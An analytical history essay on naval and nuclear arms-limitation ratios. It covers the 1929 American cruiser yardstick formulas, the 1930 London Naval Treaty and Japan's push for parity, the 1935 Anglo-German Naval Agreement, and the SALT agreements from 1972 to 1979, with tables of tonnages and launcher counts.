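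The new president, Herbert Hoover, and his Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, wanted the formula settled before any conference met. Stimson laid out the principles in late July in the U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*. The standard ship would be the new 10,000-ton cruiser with eight-inch guns. Experts would discount all other cruisers from that standard for age and gun calibre, and compare the fleets as they would stand in 1936. Stimson left out speed and armour because he thought they followed from the other factors.

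Two American formulas survive in a history held by the Navy Department Library. Jones proposed:

E = D × A × G

E is the ship's fighting value, D is its displacement in tons, A is a factor for age, and G is a factor for guns. A starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 a year, so a cruiser keeps 60 percent of its value at twenty years, when it would be scrapped. Braisted reports that Jones set G at 1.00 for the eight-inch gun and 0.96 for the six-inch gun. Jones set them so close because sailors could load the smaller gun by hand and fire it faster, and because he thought it was just as effective at normal battle ranges.

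The General Board, the committee of senior officers that had wanted much larger fleets in 1921, preferred to leave guns out:

E = D × A, where A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

Here n is the ship's age in years and K is a number the Board supplied in a table. The value falls slowly at first and faster later. The Board put a twenty-year-old cruiser at 50 percent of its original value, which requires a K of 972 at that age.

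Both formulas value a new 10,000-ton heavy cruiser at 10,000 adjusted tons. They differ on a twelve-year-old American light cruiser of the Omaha class, with 7,500 tons and six-inch guns. Jones's formula gives it 7,500 × 0.76 × 0.96, or 5,472. The Board's, if K stays at 972, gives it 7,500 × 0.80, or about 6,030. The heavy cruiser is worth 1.33 times as much as the light one by plain tonnage, 1.66 times by the Board's formula and 1.83 times by Jones's. The United States had ten Omahas, so the choice between two formulas from the same navy changed their combined value by about 5,600 adjusted tons, most of a new light cruiser.

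The yardstick also gave each side a reason to understate the value of the ships it liked best. If the fleets had to be equal by this measure, the more an eight-inch gun counted, the fewer cruisers the United States could have. Jones had championed the heavy cruiser for years, but he now warned Hoover not to undervalue the light one. British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald, whose admirals wanted dozens of light cruisers, thought a large cruiser was worth two and a half to four and a half small ones.

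By September 1929 MacDonald had come down to fifty cruisers totaling 339,000 tons. On the 11th Hoover called the General Board to the White House and had its secretary, Captain Ghormley, apply the formula to this fleet. Counting only age and displacement, the American equivalent was twenty-one heavy cruisers, the ten Omahas and five new light cruisers. Adding the gun factor reduced the new light cruisers to four and a half. Hoover asked whether twenty-one, ten and four were the correct result, and the officers said yes. That afternoon the Secretary of the Navy brought them a draft telegram stating that they accepted these figures as parity. They refused to agree, saying they had only confirmed the president's arithmetic. After a long evening they settled for five new light cruisers rather than four.

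That left a gap of three ships, since Britain would allow the United States only eighteen heavy cruisers. In a later U.S. State Department telegram, Stimson reduced the disagreement to whether the Americans should have those three or about four smaller ships. No formula for comparing British and American cruisers could settle this, because MacDonald was thinking of Japan. He argued that twenty-three American heavy cruisers, the number first demanded, would entitle Japan to sixteen, one more than Britain's fifteen, while eighteen would entitle it to thirteen. According to the Navy Department Library history, he was applying the Washington ratio, but three-fifths of twenty-three is about fourteen. His figures fit a ratio of 70 percent. He may already have expected Japan to insist on that ratio, as the press did. A report that month in Papers Past's *Naval Parity* had Japan asking for 5:5:3½.

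The American delegation gave up the three ships early in the London conference, and Stimson remarked on the "futility" of the yardstick. Jones replied that he had meant it only for particular building programmes at a particular time. The yardstick had several weaknesses as a treaty rule. The General Board had pointed out that the age and gun factors depended entirely on the values chosen for them. The Americans had also kept their values secret from the British all summer, so the two governments never negotiated over a common formula. By the time they might have, haggling had produced numbers of ships that both could nearly accept. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) called the resulting equality "a fiction", but a harmless one as long as the powers kept the peace.

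### The numbers of 1930

The London Naval Treaty, signed on 22 April 1930, avoided the conversion problem by giving each type of ship its own limit. Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches were heavy and the rest were light. France and Italy could not agree on their relative strength and stayed out of this part of the treaty, so the limits in Article 16 applied only to the other three powers:

| Category (tons) | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of US | Japan as share of Britain |
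|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% | 73.8% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% | 52.3% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% | 67.8% |

These tonnages allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. The powers also agreed to scrap nine more battleships and postpone replacements until after 1936. This left the United States and Britain with fifteen battleships each and Japan with nine, an exact 5:5:3 ratio.

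Japan's overall share was a quarter of a percentage point below the 70 percent its navy wanted, but equality in submarines helped produce that figure. Japan already had about 78,000 tons of submarines and had asked to keep them all, but it got the same limit as everyone else and lost a third of its submarine force. The admirals in Tokyo strongly disliked this because they planned to use submarines to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific.

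In February the Americans had proposed letting Britain and the United States each copy the other's cruiser fleet exactly, an idea that Time's *Conference Brutal Parallels* attributed to Hoover. The final treaty included one conversion rate, which let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. That rate valued six-inch tonnage at only 0.66 of eight-inch tonnage. Jones's gun factor would have allowed about 10,400 tons of light cruisers for 10,000 tons of heavy ones.

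The negotiators seem to have chosen the total tonnages first and calculated that exchange rate from them. Fifteen heavy cruisers are 150,000 tons. To reach Britain's total of 339,000, the United States would need 189,000 tons of light cruisers, which is 45,500 more than its light-cruiser allowance. Divided among the three heavy cruisers it would give up, that comes to 15,166 tons each.

The 6.1-inch dividing line between light and heavy cruisers soon affected ship design. Japan built four "light" cruisers of the Mogami class, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and replaced the guns with eight-inch ones after the treaties lapsed. The United States and Britain also built large cruisers with six-inch guns. A yardstick with a gun factor of 0.96 would have reduced the advantage of building such ships, because a large light cruiser would have counted for nearly as much of the allowance as a heavy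 one.

Because these limits did not bind France and Italy, Article 21 allowed any of the three parties to raise its own limit if it felt threatened by an outside power's shipbuilding. The other two could then make a proportionate increase. The limits were a fixed ratio in normal times, but a French building programme could in principle have allowed Japan a larger navy.

### How Japan kept about 70 percent until 1936

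The American and Japanese delegations had deadlocked over whether Japan's limit on heavy cruisers should be 60 or 70 percent of the American one. Both navies considered these ships the most important type after the battleship. Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo resolved the deadlock in private talks. They agreed that the United States would keep its right to eighteen heavy cruisers but build the last three slowly, rather than settle on a ratio between the two figures.

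Under the treaty, the United States could finish fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935, the sixteenth no earlier than 1936, the seventeenth no earlier than 1937 and the eighteenth no earlier than 1938. Japan was allowed 108,400 tons throughout. Japan's tonnage would therefore be 72 percent of the American total at the end of 1935, 68 percent a year later, 64 percent in 1937 and 60 percent in 1938. Because the treaty expired on the last day of 1936, Japan would never fall far below 70 percent while it was in force, although the treaty's full limits set the ratio at 60 percent. The parties also agreed to meet again in 1935, and the treaty was not to prejudice the position any of them took then.

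The United States gave up little by making the promise. According to Braisted, Admiral William Pratt, the delegation's naval adviser, approved it because he did not expect Congress to pay for a full 5:5:3 fleet by 1936. Japan was also ahead in finished cruisers in 1930, so the treaty held its cruiser strength in place while the Americans caught up. This worried Japan's naval staff, because the ratio would get worse for Japan every year from 1935. A new conference was due that year, and the Americans would arrive with ships already on the slipways.

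### The ratio becomes a question of status

Kato Kanji, chief of the Japanese Naval General Staff, had opposed Kato Tomosaburo (no relation) at Washington, where Tomosaburo accepted 60 percent. When Japan took that ratio, Kato Kanji swore that war with America had begun that day. In 1930 he insisted on a clear 70 percent in heavy cruisers and spoke of the empire's honour as well as its safety. Seventy percent of the final American allowance would have been 126,000 tons, which was 17,600 more than Japan received, a difference of less than two ships.

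Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi replied that if the talks broke down, Japan would face an arms race it could not win. Stimson meanwhile hinted that the United States and Britain might sign without Japan. Hamaguchi went to the emperor, who told him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty, and Kato had to give way.

His supporters then attacked how the cabinet had reached its decision. The Japanese constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and the chiefs of staff advised him on questions of command without going through the cabinet. A separate article let the emperor fix the size of the forces. The government and the constitutional lawyers on its side treated size as ordinary state business because it involved budgets and treaties. Kato's side argued that no cabinet could settle the size of the fleet against the advice of the officers who had to fight with it,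 and accused Hamaguchi of infringing the right of supreme command. The main opposition party, the Seiyukai, took up the charge in parliament.

The disagreement about cruisers had become one about who governed Japan. This made later compromise much harder, because any civilian who accepted less than the naval staff wanted could expect to be accused of usurping the emperor's authority. Hamaguchi got the treaty through the Privy Council in October. Six weeks later a nationalist shot him at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following year. Kato resigned but kept up his campaign inside the navy, and by the middle of the decade his allies had driven most of the officers who supported the treaties out of influential posts.

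### The common upper limit and the walkout

When the powers began preliminary talks in London in the autumn of 1934, Japan asked for a common upper limit instead of the 70 percent it had sought earlier. The British, American and Japanese navies would have the same maximum tonnage, and each could choose which ships to build within it. This was an equal ceiling, as in the invented case of A and B. If the powers had set it at the American total for the four categories limited in 1930, Japan could have increased its combined tonnage in those categories by 43 percent. Japan also proposed to abolish or greatly reduce battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which it classed as offensive weapons.

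Japan's delegates said that a sovereign state could not accept permanent inferiority. The Americans and British answered that equal fleets would not make the three countries equally safe. Japan could keep its whole navy in the western Pacific, but the United States had two coasts to defend and Britain had an empire to protect, so neither could send its whole fleet there.

Both arguments were sincere enough, but the demand for parity is hard to explain by defence alone. The navy had earlier reasoned that 70 percent was enough for defence, and by that reasoning parity would have given Japan a large margin. If the aim was to remove the insult of a lower ratio, Japan needed parity, because 70 percent would have been no better than 60.

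On 29 December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was ending the Washington treaty, which therefore lapsed at the end of 1936, on the same day the London treaty expired. The second London conference opened in December 1935. After about six weeks of talks the other delegations still refused the common upper limit, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the American press took the news calmly. The Los Angeles Times wrote, "So now for a naval race!", and the Washington Post saw "no cause for excitement".

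### Whether the ratio or the war in China broke the system

Those who blame the ratio can point out that Kato Kanji formed his faction in the 1920s, in direct response to the 60 percent limit, when Japan was on fairly good terms with both other powers. His opposition to the treaties therefore predated the war in China. The limit gave him a simple grievance to put to the public and younger officers, and each conference revived it. In 1934 Japan objected to the ratio itself, so a modest improvement in the numbers would not have met its demand.

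Japan accepted the ratio for more than a decade and agreed to a new treaty in 1930. If the number had been intolerable in itself, Japan might have been expected to leave during the 1920s, when it was limited to 60 percent in battleships and had no prospect of better terms for other ships. By 1934 its terms had improved, but its situation had changed much more. The army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan had announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933 after the League condemned the conquest. A government that expected further American opposition in China had a stronger reason to want a navy free of treaty limits, and civilian politicians had less power to overrule the officers who demanded one.

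American shipbuilding also mattered. For most of the 1920s Congress did not fund all the ships the treaties allowed, so the actual balance was better for Japan than the legal one. In 1934 President Roosevelt persuaded Congress to authorise more than a hundred ships, enough to bring the navy up to its treaty limits over the following years. Japan gave its notice nine months later. The law probably did not create the demand for parity, since the naval staff already strongly supported it, but it meant that Japan's actual strength relative to the United States would soon fall to the 60 percent limit.

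According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, London and Washington had less reason to want a treaty by the mid-1930s. In 1930 governments had seen cutting naval budgets as a cure for the Depression, but a few years later they saw warship orders as a way to create jobs. Neither Roosevelt nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, put his prestige behind the talks, and both countries expected to win a naval race if one came.

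Japanese policy in Asia explains the timing of the system's breakdown better than the ratio does. In 1930 a cabinet that wanted good relations with the West could still push a treaty through against its own naval staff, but after Manchuria no cabinet tried. The ratio had already helped Kato's faction win control of the navy, and it made equality Japan's condition for any new agreement. An equal ceiling would have removed that grievance, but the United States and Britain would probably not have offered one to a country that was expanding in China. A more generous fixed ratio in 1922 might have made the treaty easier for its supporters in Tokyo to defend, though the American delegation had refused one.

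Britain, the United States and France signed another treaty in March 1936. It limited the size and guns of individual ships and required the parties to tell one another what they were building, but it set no ratio and no ceiling on fleet size.

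## The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935: a ratio that moved with the rival's fleet

In 1935, while Japan was leaving the naval treaties because it would no longer accept a 60 percent ratio, Germany offered to limit its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. That was much more than Germany was allowed under the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed in 1919. The treaty had left it six armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons, six light cruisers, some small craft and no submarines, a little over 100,000 tons in all. By 1935 Hitler's government was breaking these limits. Hitler said in a speech on 21 May that 35 percent of the British fleet would satisfy him, and in early June Joachim von Ribbentrop led a delegation to London. According to Hansard (1935), Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the Germans had begun by asking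 whether Britain accepted the ratio for all time, and had made it clear that the rest of the talks depended on the answer.

Britain accepted two weeks later. On 18 June Ribbentrop and Sir Samuel Hoare, the British foreign secretary, exchanged letters that they called "a permanent and definite agreement". The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) reproduces the letters.

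### How the floating ratio worked

Germany's total tonnage, G, was never to exceed 35 percent of B, the combined tonnage of all the British Commonwealth's navies:

G ≤ 0.35 × B

For B, the two governments would use the tonnage defined by the naval treaties or, if no treaty limited it in future, the Commonwealth's actual tonnage. Monsell worked out the German allowances from the British limits for the end of 1936. The United Press Association's *No Competitive Building* reported his figures for every category except aircraft carriers. The carrier allowance follows from the Washington limit.

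| Category | British limit (tons) | German share | German allowance (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | about 475,000 | 35% | about 166,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 35% | 47,250 |
| Cruisers | 339,000 | 35% | 118,650 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 35% | 52,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 45% | 23,715 |
| Total | about 1,151,000 | 35% | 403,008 |

The category allowances add up to about 5,200 tons more than the overall limit. Germany could have 45 percent of British submarine tonnage but had to stay within 35 percent overall, so it had to give up other ships to make room for the extra submarines. It could also claim full equality in submarines if it decided that circumstances required this. It only had to give Britain notice and hold a "friendly discussion" first. Equality would have required giving up about 34,000 tons of other ships, roughly one large battleship.

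Germany's allowance rose or fell by 35,000 tons for every 100,000 tons that Britain added or scrapped. Replacing an old British ship with a new one of equal weight left the allowance unchanged. The United States later used the same form of limit when it tied some chip sales to a share of US sales.

This made it expensive for Britain to build against anyone else. Suppose it wanted a home fleet 1.5 times the size of Germany's, the margin that naval planners commonly thought an attacker needed. With Germany at 403,000 tons, Britain would keep about 605,000 tons at home and could send the other 547,000 elsewhere. To send another 100,000 tons to Singapore against Japan, it would have to build about 210,000, because Germany could then add 74,000 tons and Britain would need 110,000 of its new tons at home to keep its margin. If Germany's limit had been fixed at 403,000 tons, Britain would have needed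 to build only the 100,000.

Ships take years to build, so Germany also had to know how large the British fleet was going to be. Britain sent Germany forecasts of how large its fleet would be at the end of 1942 and 1943. The *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939) explains that the only purpose of these forecasts was to let Germany use its full quota.

Germany promised to respect the ratio whatever other countries built. If "abnormal and exceptional construction" elsewhere violently upset the naval balance, Germany could ask Britain to examine the situation, but the ratio would stand unless both agreed to change it. By contrast, the London treaty of 1930 let a party that felt threatened raise its own limit. When the Labour MP Seymour Cocks asked whether Britain could release Germany from the quota under this clause of the 1935 agreement, Monsell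 would say only that the terms were perfectly clear. Cocks called the agreement a "very slipshod document", as Hansard's *Naval Armaments (Anglo-German Agreement)* records. Construction elsewhere could still raise Germany's allowance indirectly, for example if France built more ships and Britain enlarged its own fleet in response.

A quota in tons rarely divides evenly into ships. Britain's limit for heavy cruisers was 146,800 tons, so Germany's 35 percent share was 51,380 tons, enough for five ships of 10,000 tons with 1,380 tons left over. The two governments agreed to settle such remainders so that Germany could use its whole tonnage, as long as the adjustments caused no substantial or permanent departure from 35 percent overall.

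### Why the Admiralty accepted

Monsell defended the agreement in a Commons debate in July, printed in Hansard's *Admiralty Office*. He would have preferred Germany not to enlarge its fleet at all, but he said Britain could view 35 percent "without undue anxiety". Germany had already laid down the ships without asking anyone. He asked his critics what they would have done if Hitler had demanded 50 or 100 percent. The only alternatives he saw to a deal were to stop Germany by force, which hardly anyone in Parliament wanted, or to undertake a large and wasteful expansion of the British navy.

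He also argued that delay had worsened the terms Germany offered. In January 1934 Germany was prepared to accept an army of 300,000 men, but by the time of the debate the figure was 550,000. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1935) made the same argument for accepting the naval offer while it lasted.

A permanent ratio appealed to Britain because Germany could not lawfully outbuild Britain to narrow its lead, as it had tried to do before 1914. Lord Beatty, who had commanded the British fleet at the end of the First World War, told the House of Lords that there would now be at least one country with which Britain was not competing.

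The Admiralty had another reason to favor a ratio for each type of ship. In December 1934 its director of plans, Captain Edward King, had argued that the most dangerous German navy would be one of cruisers, submarines and heavily armed raiders designed to attack merchant shipping. A small copy of the British fleet would be easier to defeat. The category quotas pushed Germany toward such a copy, although the submarine exception worked against this.

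Winston Churchill, then a critic of the government from within its own party, objected that the ratio ignored the age of ships. Germany's 35 percent would consist almost entirely of new ships, while all but three of Britain's fifteen capital ships would be past their replacement age by the end of 1936. If a twenty-year-old ship is worth 60 percent of a new one, as in Admiral Jones's cruiser formula, 35 tons of new German ships are worth 58 percent as much as 100 tons of old British ones. Churchill expected that Britain would have to rebuild half its fleet while Germany built up to its quota, and that the British fleet would have to stay in the North Sea, unable to protect British interests in the Far East. He blamed this on German rearmament rather than on the agreement.

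### France, Italy and the Treaty of Versailles

Two months before the talks, at Stresa in Italy, Britain had joined France and Italy in opposing any one-sided repudiation of treaties that endangered peace. In February it had agreed with France that new arms limits for Germany should be part of a general European settlement. The naval agreement gave Germany much of what it wanted from such a settlement without requiring it to rejoin the League of Nations or sign a security pact.

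The British government said it had told France the outline on 7 June and had received the French view before it signed. Cocks told the Commons that the French note arrived on the morning of 18 June, objected to the deal and asked for more discussion, and that Britain signed a few hours later. France therefore had no chance to change the terms. The naval committee of the French Chamber of Deputies then declared that France had regained complete freedom in naval matters until new agreements were made. Hoare also acknowledged, in Hansard's *Naval Armaments (Anglo-German Agreement)*, that he had not asked the Baltic states for their views, although a German fleet of this size would dominate their sea.

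Monsell calculated that France, with about half of Britain's tonnage, would have a permanent lead of more than 40 percent over Germany, whereas before 1914 the French fleet had been about 30 percent weaker than the German. This was true of total tonnage, but Cocks pointed out that France's modern battleships, including planned ones, came to 154,000 tons, less than the 166,000 that Germany could build. France had also accepted a third of the British battleship limit at Washington, and Germany was now to get slightly more than a third.

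The government said little about whether the agreement was legal. When the Labour MP George Hall asked Monsell whether it violated the Treaty of Versailles, Monsell asked for notice of the question and doubted that Hall had put it to the right department. Britain could waive only its own objection to German battleships, not those of the other signatories.

Hoerber (2009), in *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939*, treats the British decision as part of a consistent policy of limiting navies by treaty and bringing Germany back among the European powers as an equal. Harsher historians have seen British ministers as credulous and deceived by Hitler. In the debates of 1935, MPs raised nearly all of the risks within five weeks, which counts against the idea that nobody understood them. Monsell argued that refusal would be worse, which was plausible if the ratio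 would actually hold Germany back.

### A licence to build

Hall called the agreement "rearmament with a vengeance". It let Germany build nearly four times the tonnage Versailles had allowed, though its existing fleet was far smaller than that. Germany had already begun a programme of two battleships, two heavy cruisers, sixteen destroyers and twenty-eight submarines, about 107,500 tons by Cocks's figures. Churchill estimated that four programmes of that size would bring Germany close to its quota by 1939 or 1940.

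Germany did not build up to its quota of capital ships. Hoerber's list shows that by April 1939 it had completed five modern ones, two battleships and three smaller "pocket battleships". Together they weighed 99,500 tons, or 21 percent of the British limit of 1936. Shortages of steel, labour and time limited the German battle fleet more than the agreement did. The quota mattered more for some smaller ships. According to the British Government, it kept Germany from building more than five heavy cruisers.

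The weights on Hoerber's list are higher than the ones Germany declared:

| Ships | Declared tons, each | Actual tons, each |
|---|---|---|
| Three pocket battleships | 10,000 | 11,700 to 12,100 |
| Scharnhorst and Gneisenau | 26,000 | 31,800 |
| Bismarck and Tirpitz | 35,000 | 41,700 and 42,900 |

The seven ships came to 152,000 tons as declared and 184,100 in fact, so Germany had hidden the equivalent of one more battleship. Only the declared total fits within the 166,000 tons on Monsell's list. That comparison overstates the breach of the quota, since Germany finished the Bismarck and the Tirpitz only after it had left the agreement, and its allowance would have risen with British building. The false figures did more to undermine the limit of 35,000 tons for a single battleship, which Germany had accepted in a second agreement with Britain in 1937. A designer who secretly uses 41,700 tons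 can give a ship thicker armour or more powerful engines than a rival who keeps to the limit can.

Both sides were supposed to use standard displacement, as defined at Washington, but Britain had no means of checking Germany's figures, and Hoare confirmed to Parliament that the agreement did not provide for mutual inspection. Churchill warned the Commons against gullibility because Germany had laid down two battleships in 1934 without the Admiralty's knowledge. He put each at 26,000 tons, which was the false German figure.

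### The submarine claim and the end of the agreement

In December 1938 Germany claimed its right to equality in submarines. At the 1936 limits this would have raised its allowance from 23,715 tons to 52,700. Hoerber reports from Admiralty papers that Germany wrote on 10 December, citing a Soviet threat among other reasons, that Britain replied four days later, and that the two sides met in Berlin on 30 December. Britain could try to dissuade Germany, but it had promised in 1935 that Germany could go ahead after discussion, even if Britain disagreed.

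By the following spring Germany had occupied Prague and Britain had promised to defend Poland. On 27 April 1939 the German Government (1939) declared in a memorandum that Britain was pursuing a policy of "encirclement" and had thereby destroyed the basis of the naval agreement. It said it had offered the ratio because it was convinced that the two countries would never fight again. Hoerber similarly interprets the 1935 agreement as Hitler's first step toward an alliance. But the letters contained no condition about British policy in Europe. Britain replied in June that the agreement was permanent, that neither side could end it alone, and that Germany had not asked for talks. It cancelled its forecasts and asked how Germany would ensure that a new agreement could be ended only with both parties' consent.

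The "permanent" agreement had lasted less than four years. The Washington treaty, which any party could leave on two years' notice, lasted fourteen.

The ratio would have begun to constrain Germany seriously in the 1940s. Early in 1939 Hitler ordered the Z Plan, a programme for a fleet with ten battleships and four aircraft carriers by 1948. Even at 35,000 tons each, the ten battleships would have weighed 350,000 tons, and Britain would have needed a million tons of capital ships for the ratio to allow them. A country whose limit is far above what it has gives up little by signing, and it can leave when the limit starts to constrain it. Britain, by contrast, accepted the breach of Versailles and strained its relations with France as soon as it signed.

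A limit on how much Germany could build each year would have tested its intentions much sooner. If the fleet had grown evenly from about 100,000 tons to 403,000 by 1942, the date Monsell was using for his talks with other powers, Germany would have added about 43,000 tons a year. Its first programme alone would have used up two and a half years of that allowance. Churchill pressed the government in the July debate to say how fast Germany planned to build, which he thought Parliament needed to know as much as the ratio. Hitler might well have refused a yearly limit, but Britain would then have learned this in 1935, before giving up its legal objection to the ships.

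## SALT and its successors: from frozen missile launchers to equal ceilings

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, in 1969. Their first limit on long-range nuclear missiles was the Interim Agreement, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It was a freeze, and did not tie one side's forces to the other's as Britain and Germany had done in 1935. The two countries meant it to last five years while they negotiated something more complete. On the same day, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country the same small amount of missile defence.

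### What the freeze covered

The Interim Agreement limited launchers, meaning the underground silos that hold intercontinental missiles and the tubes that hold missiles on submarines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces the text. Neither country could start building fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. This part of the agreement contains no totals. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it held the United States to 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618. A protocol gave numbers for submarines:

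| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, finished or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, finished or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed, after scrapping older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its baseline for submarine launchers only by scrapping an equal number of old launchers on land or at sea, so its total could not rise. The Soviet Union could therefore have at most 2,358 launchers, 38 percent more than the United States. Adding the Soviet limits of 1,618 land-based launchers and 950 submarine launchers overstates that total by 210.

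The freeze did not cover bombers or land-based missiles on mobile launchers. The Americans had wanted to ban the mobile missiles, but six days before the signing they withdrew the proposal and announced instead that they would regard any such deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

### How the two sides set the baseline

Moscow gave the American negotiators no list of its launchers, so the baseline for Soviet forces started from an American intelligence estimate, which the two sides then haggled over. Silos were easy to count because satellites could photograph them. Submarines were harder because the freeze included boats under construction, and the Soviet Union built them under cover.

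In the last days of the talks, the Soviet side proposed a starting point of 48 modern submarines. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had taken over the submarine question himself, and he told the American delegation that 48 was unacceptable (Kissinger 1972, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). He wanted about 41 to 43, which he said matched the real situation. He also needed Congress to see the Soviet Union retire some old boats on its way to 62.

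The Americans proposed 740 launchers. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, told Kissinger in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* that this figure started from a CIA estimate of 41 to 43 submarines of the newest type, the Y class, with 608 to 652 launchers. Since 740 is 88 above the top of that range, it presumably also covered older nuclear submarines and some margin for error.

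The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* shows the Soviet deputy premier, Leonid Smirnov, multiplying 48 submarines by 16 launchers each to get 768. He said he wanted a total that divided evenly among submarines, and 740 is not divisible by 16. Kissinger replied that the difficulty was the politics, not the arithmetic.

The Soviet ceiling would have been 950 launchers with a baseline of either 740 or 768, but the baseline determined how many old launchers the Soviet Union had to scrap to reach it. From 740 it had to scrap 210, and from 768 it would have had to scrap 182. Moscow therefore had the usual reason under a freeze to press for a high count.

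Many of the Soviet launchers counted under the freeze were unfinished. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,527 land-based and 516 submarine launchers in operation on 1 October 1972, more than four months after the signing. On that estimate, at least 224 of the 740 submarine launchers were not yet in service. The Interim Agreement counted a submarine in full once construction had begun, whereas Hughes's experts had credited unfinished battleships in proportion to the work done.

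Smith and Kissinger also disagreed about the old G-class diesel submarines, which carried about 60 short-range missiles and had to surface to fire them. According to the State Department's account, Kissinger asked how such missiles, less than 3 percent of the Soviet force, could be a "free ride". He expected the Soviet Union to give up 240 older launchers in exchange for its new ones. In the end, the G-class boats counted only if they received modern missiles.

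### Why Washington accepted the lower numbers

The administration defended the freeze mainly by comparing it with what would have happened without it. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of notes defending the agreement, put Soviet production at eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern boats and more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. The United States was building no new missile submarines, and even if it hurried, its next type would not be ready before 1978 or 1979. The freeze therefore stopped a Soviet programme and required almost no change to American plans.

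An analysis reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) criticised this argument for comparing the agreement with a forecast and ignoring the balance when the talks began in 1969. The Soviet Union had built a great deal since then. The forecast was also more convincing for submarines than for land-based missiles. Even according to the briefing notes, Moscow might not have intended to build more silos. Later in 1972, the CIA concluded that the large Soviet programmes for land-based missiles had run their course and that the next phase would emphasise quality.

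The second argument was that launchers were a poor measure of strength. The United States had begun to fit missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union had not yet deployed such missiles. The United States also had more than twice as many heavy bombers. American aircraft in Europe and on carriers could reach Soviet territory, and Britain and France had their own nuclear forces.

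The Soviet Union made almost the same argument from the other side. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, declared that the United States and its allies together could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers, including 41 American boats with 656 launchers. If the allies built more, he said, the Soviet Union would have the right to match the increase. He called the Soviet Union's higher submarine limit only partial compensation for the American advantage. Smith rejected the claim, and Semenov repeated it on the day of the signing. If the United States had accepted it, a British decision to build submarines could have raised the Soviet limit. The 1930 London treaty had a similar clause covering construction by outside powers.

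### Senator Jackson's amendment

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, objected that the agreement put the Soviet advantage in launchers in writing, while the American advantage in warheads was only temporary. Soviet missiles were also larger and could lift more weight, so the Soviet Union could lead in warheads too once its engineers learned to divide that weight among several warheads. That prediction was sound for land-based missiles.

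*The Aftermath of SALT* records that Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972 with an amendment by Jackson, which the administration supported. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". It cited the equality in the missile-defence treaty as its model.

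The word "intercontinental" excluded American aircraft in Europe and the British and French forces, which the administration had just used to justify the unequal numbers. Jackson was asking for equality in the forces where the United States was behind, without counting others where it was ahead. The amendment only "urged and requested", so it did not legally bind the president. But a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and no president could expect to get them for a second agreement with lower American limits.

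### Equal numbers at Vladivostok

In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok that each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers combined. Up to 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with several warheads. Japan had demanded an equal ceiling of this kind in 1934, calling it the "common upper limit", but did not get it.

The agreement also let each side choose its own mix of delivery vehicles. The Soviet Union could keep most of its force on land, and the United States could use a larger share of its allowance for bombers. Legal scholars Firmage and Henry considered the ceiling on all delivery vehicles the main tangible advance of the agreement. They also noted that the United States benefited from leaving out its aircraft based in Europe, along with the British and French forces. The Soviet Union had wanted to count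 the American aircraft but gave way. The United States in turn let the Soviet Union keep its heavy missiles, which had no American equivalent.

The two governments took almost five more years to turn these numbers into a treaty, SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979. The treaty came with an agreed database, the first in which the Soviet Union formally declared how many strategic weapons it had. A ceiling on a combined total required this in a way that the 1972 ban on new silos had not. The declared figures on the day of signing were:

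| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers for missiles with several warheads | 1,046 | 752 |

The Soviet Union had made full use of the 1972 replacement rule. It had reached its limit of 950 submarine launchers and had 220 fewer silos. The United States had the same launchers as before.

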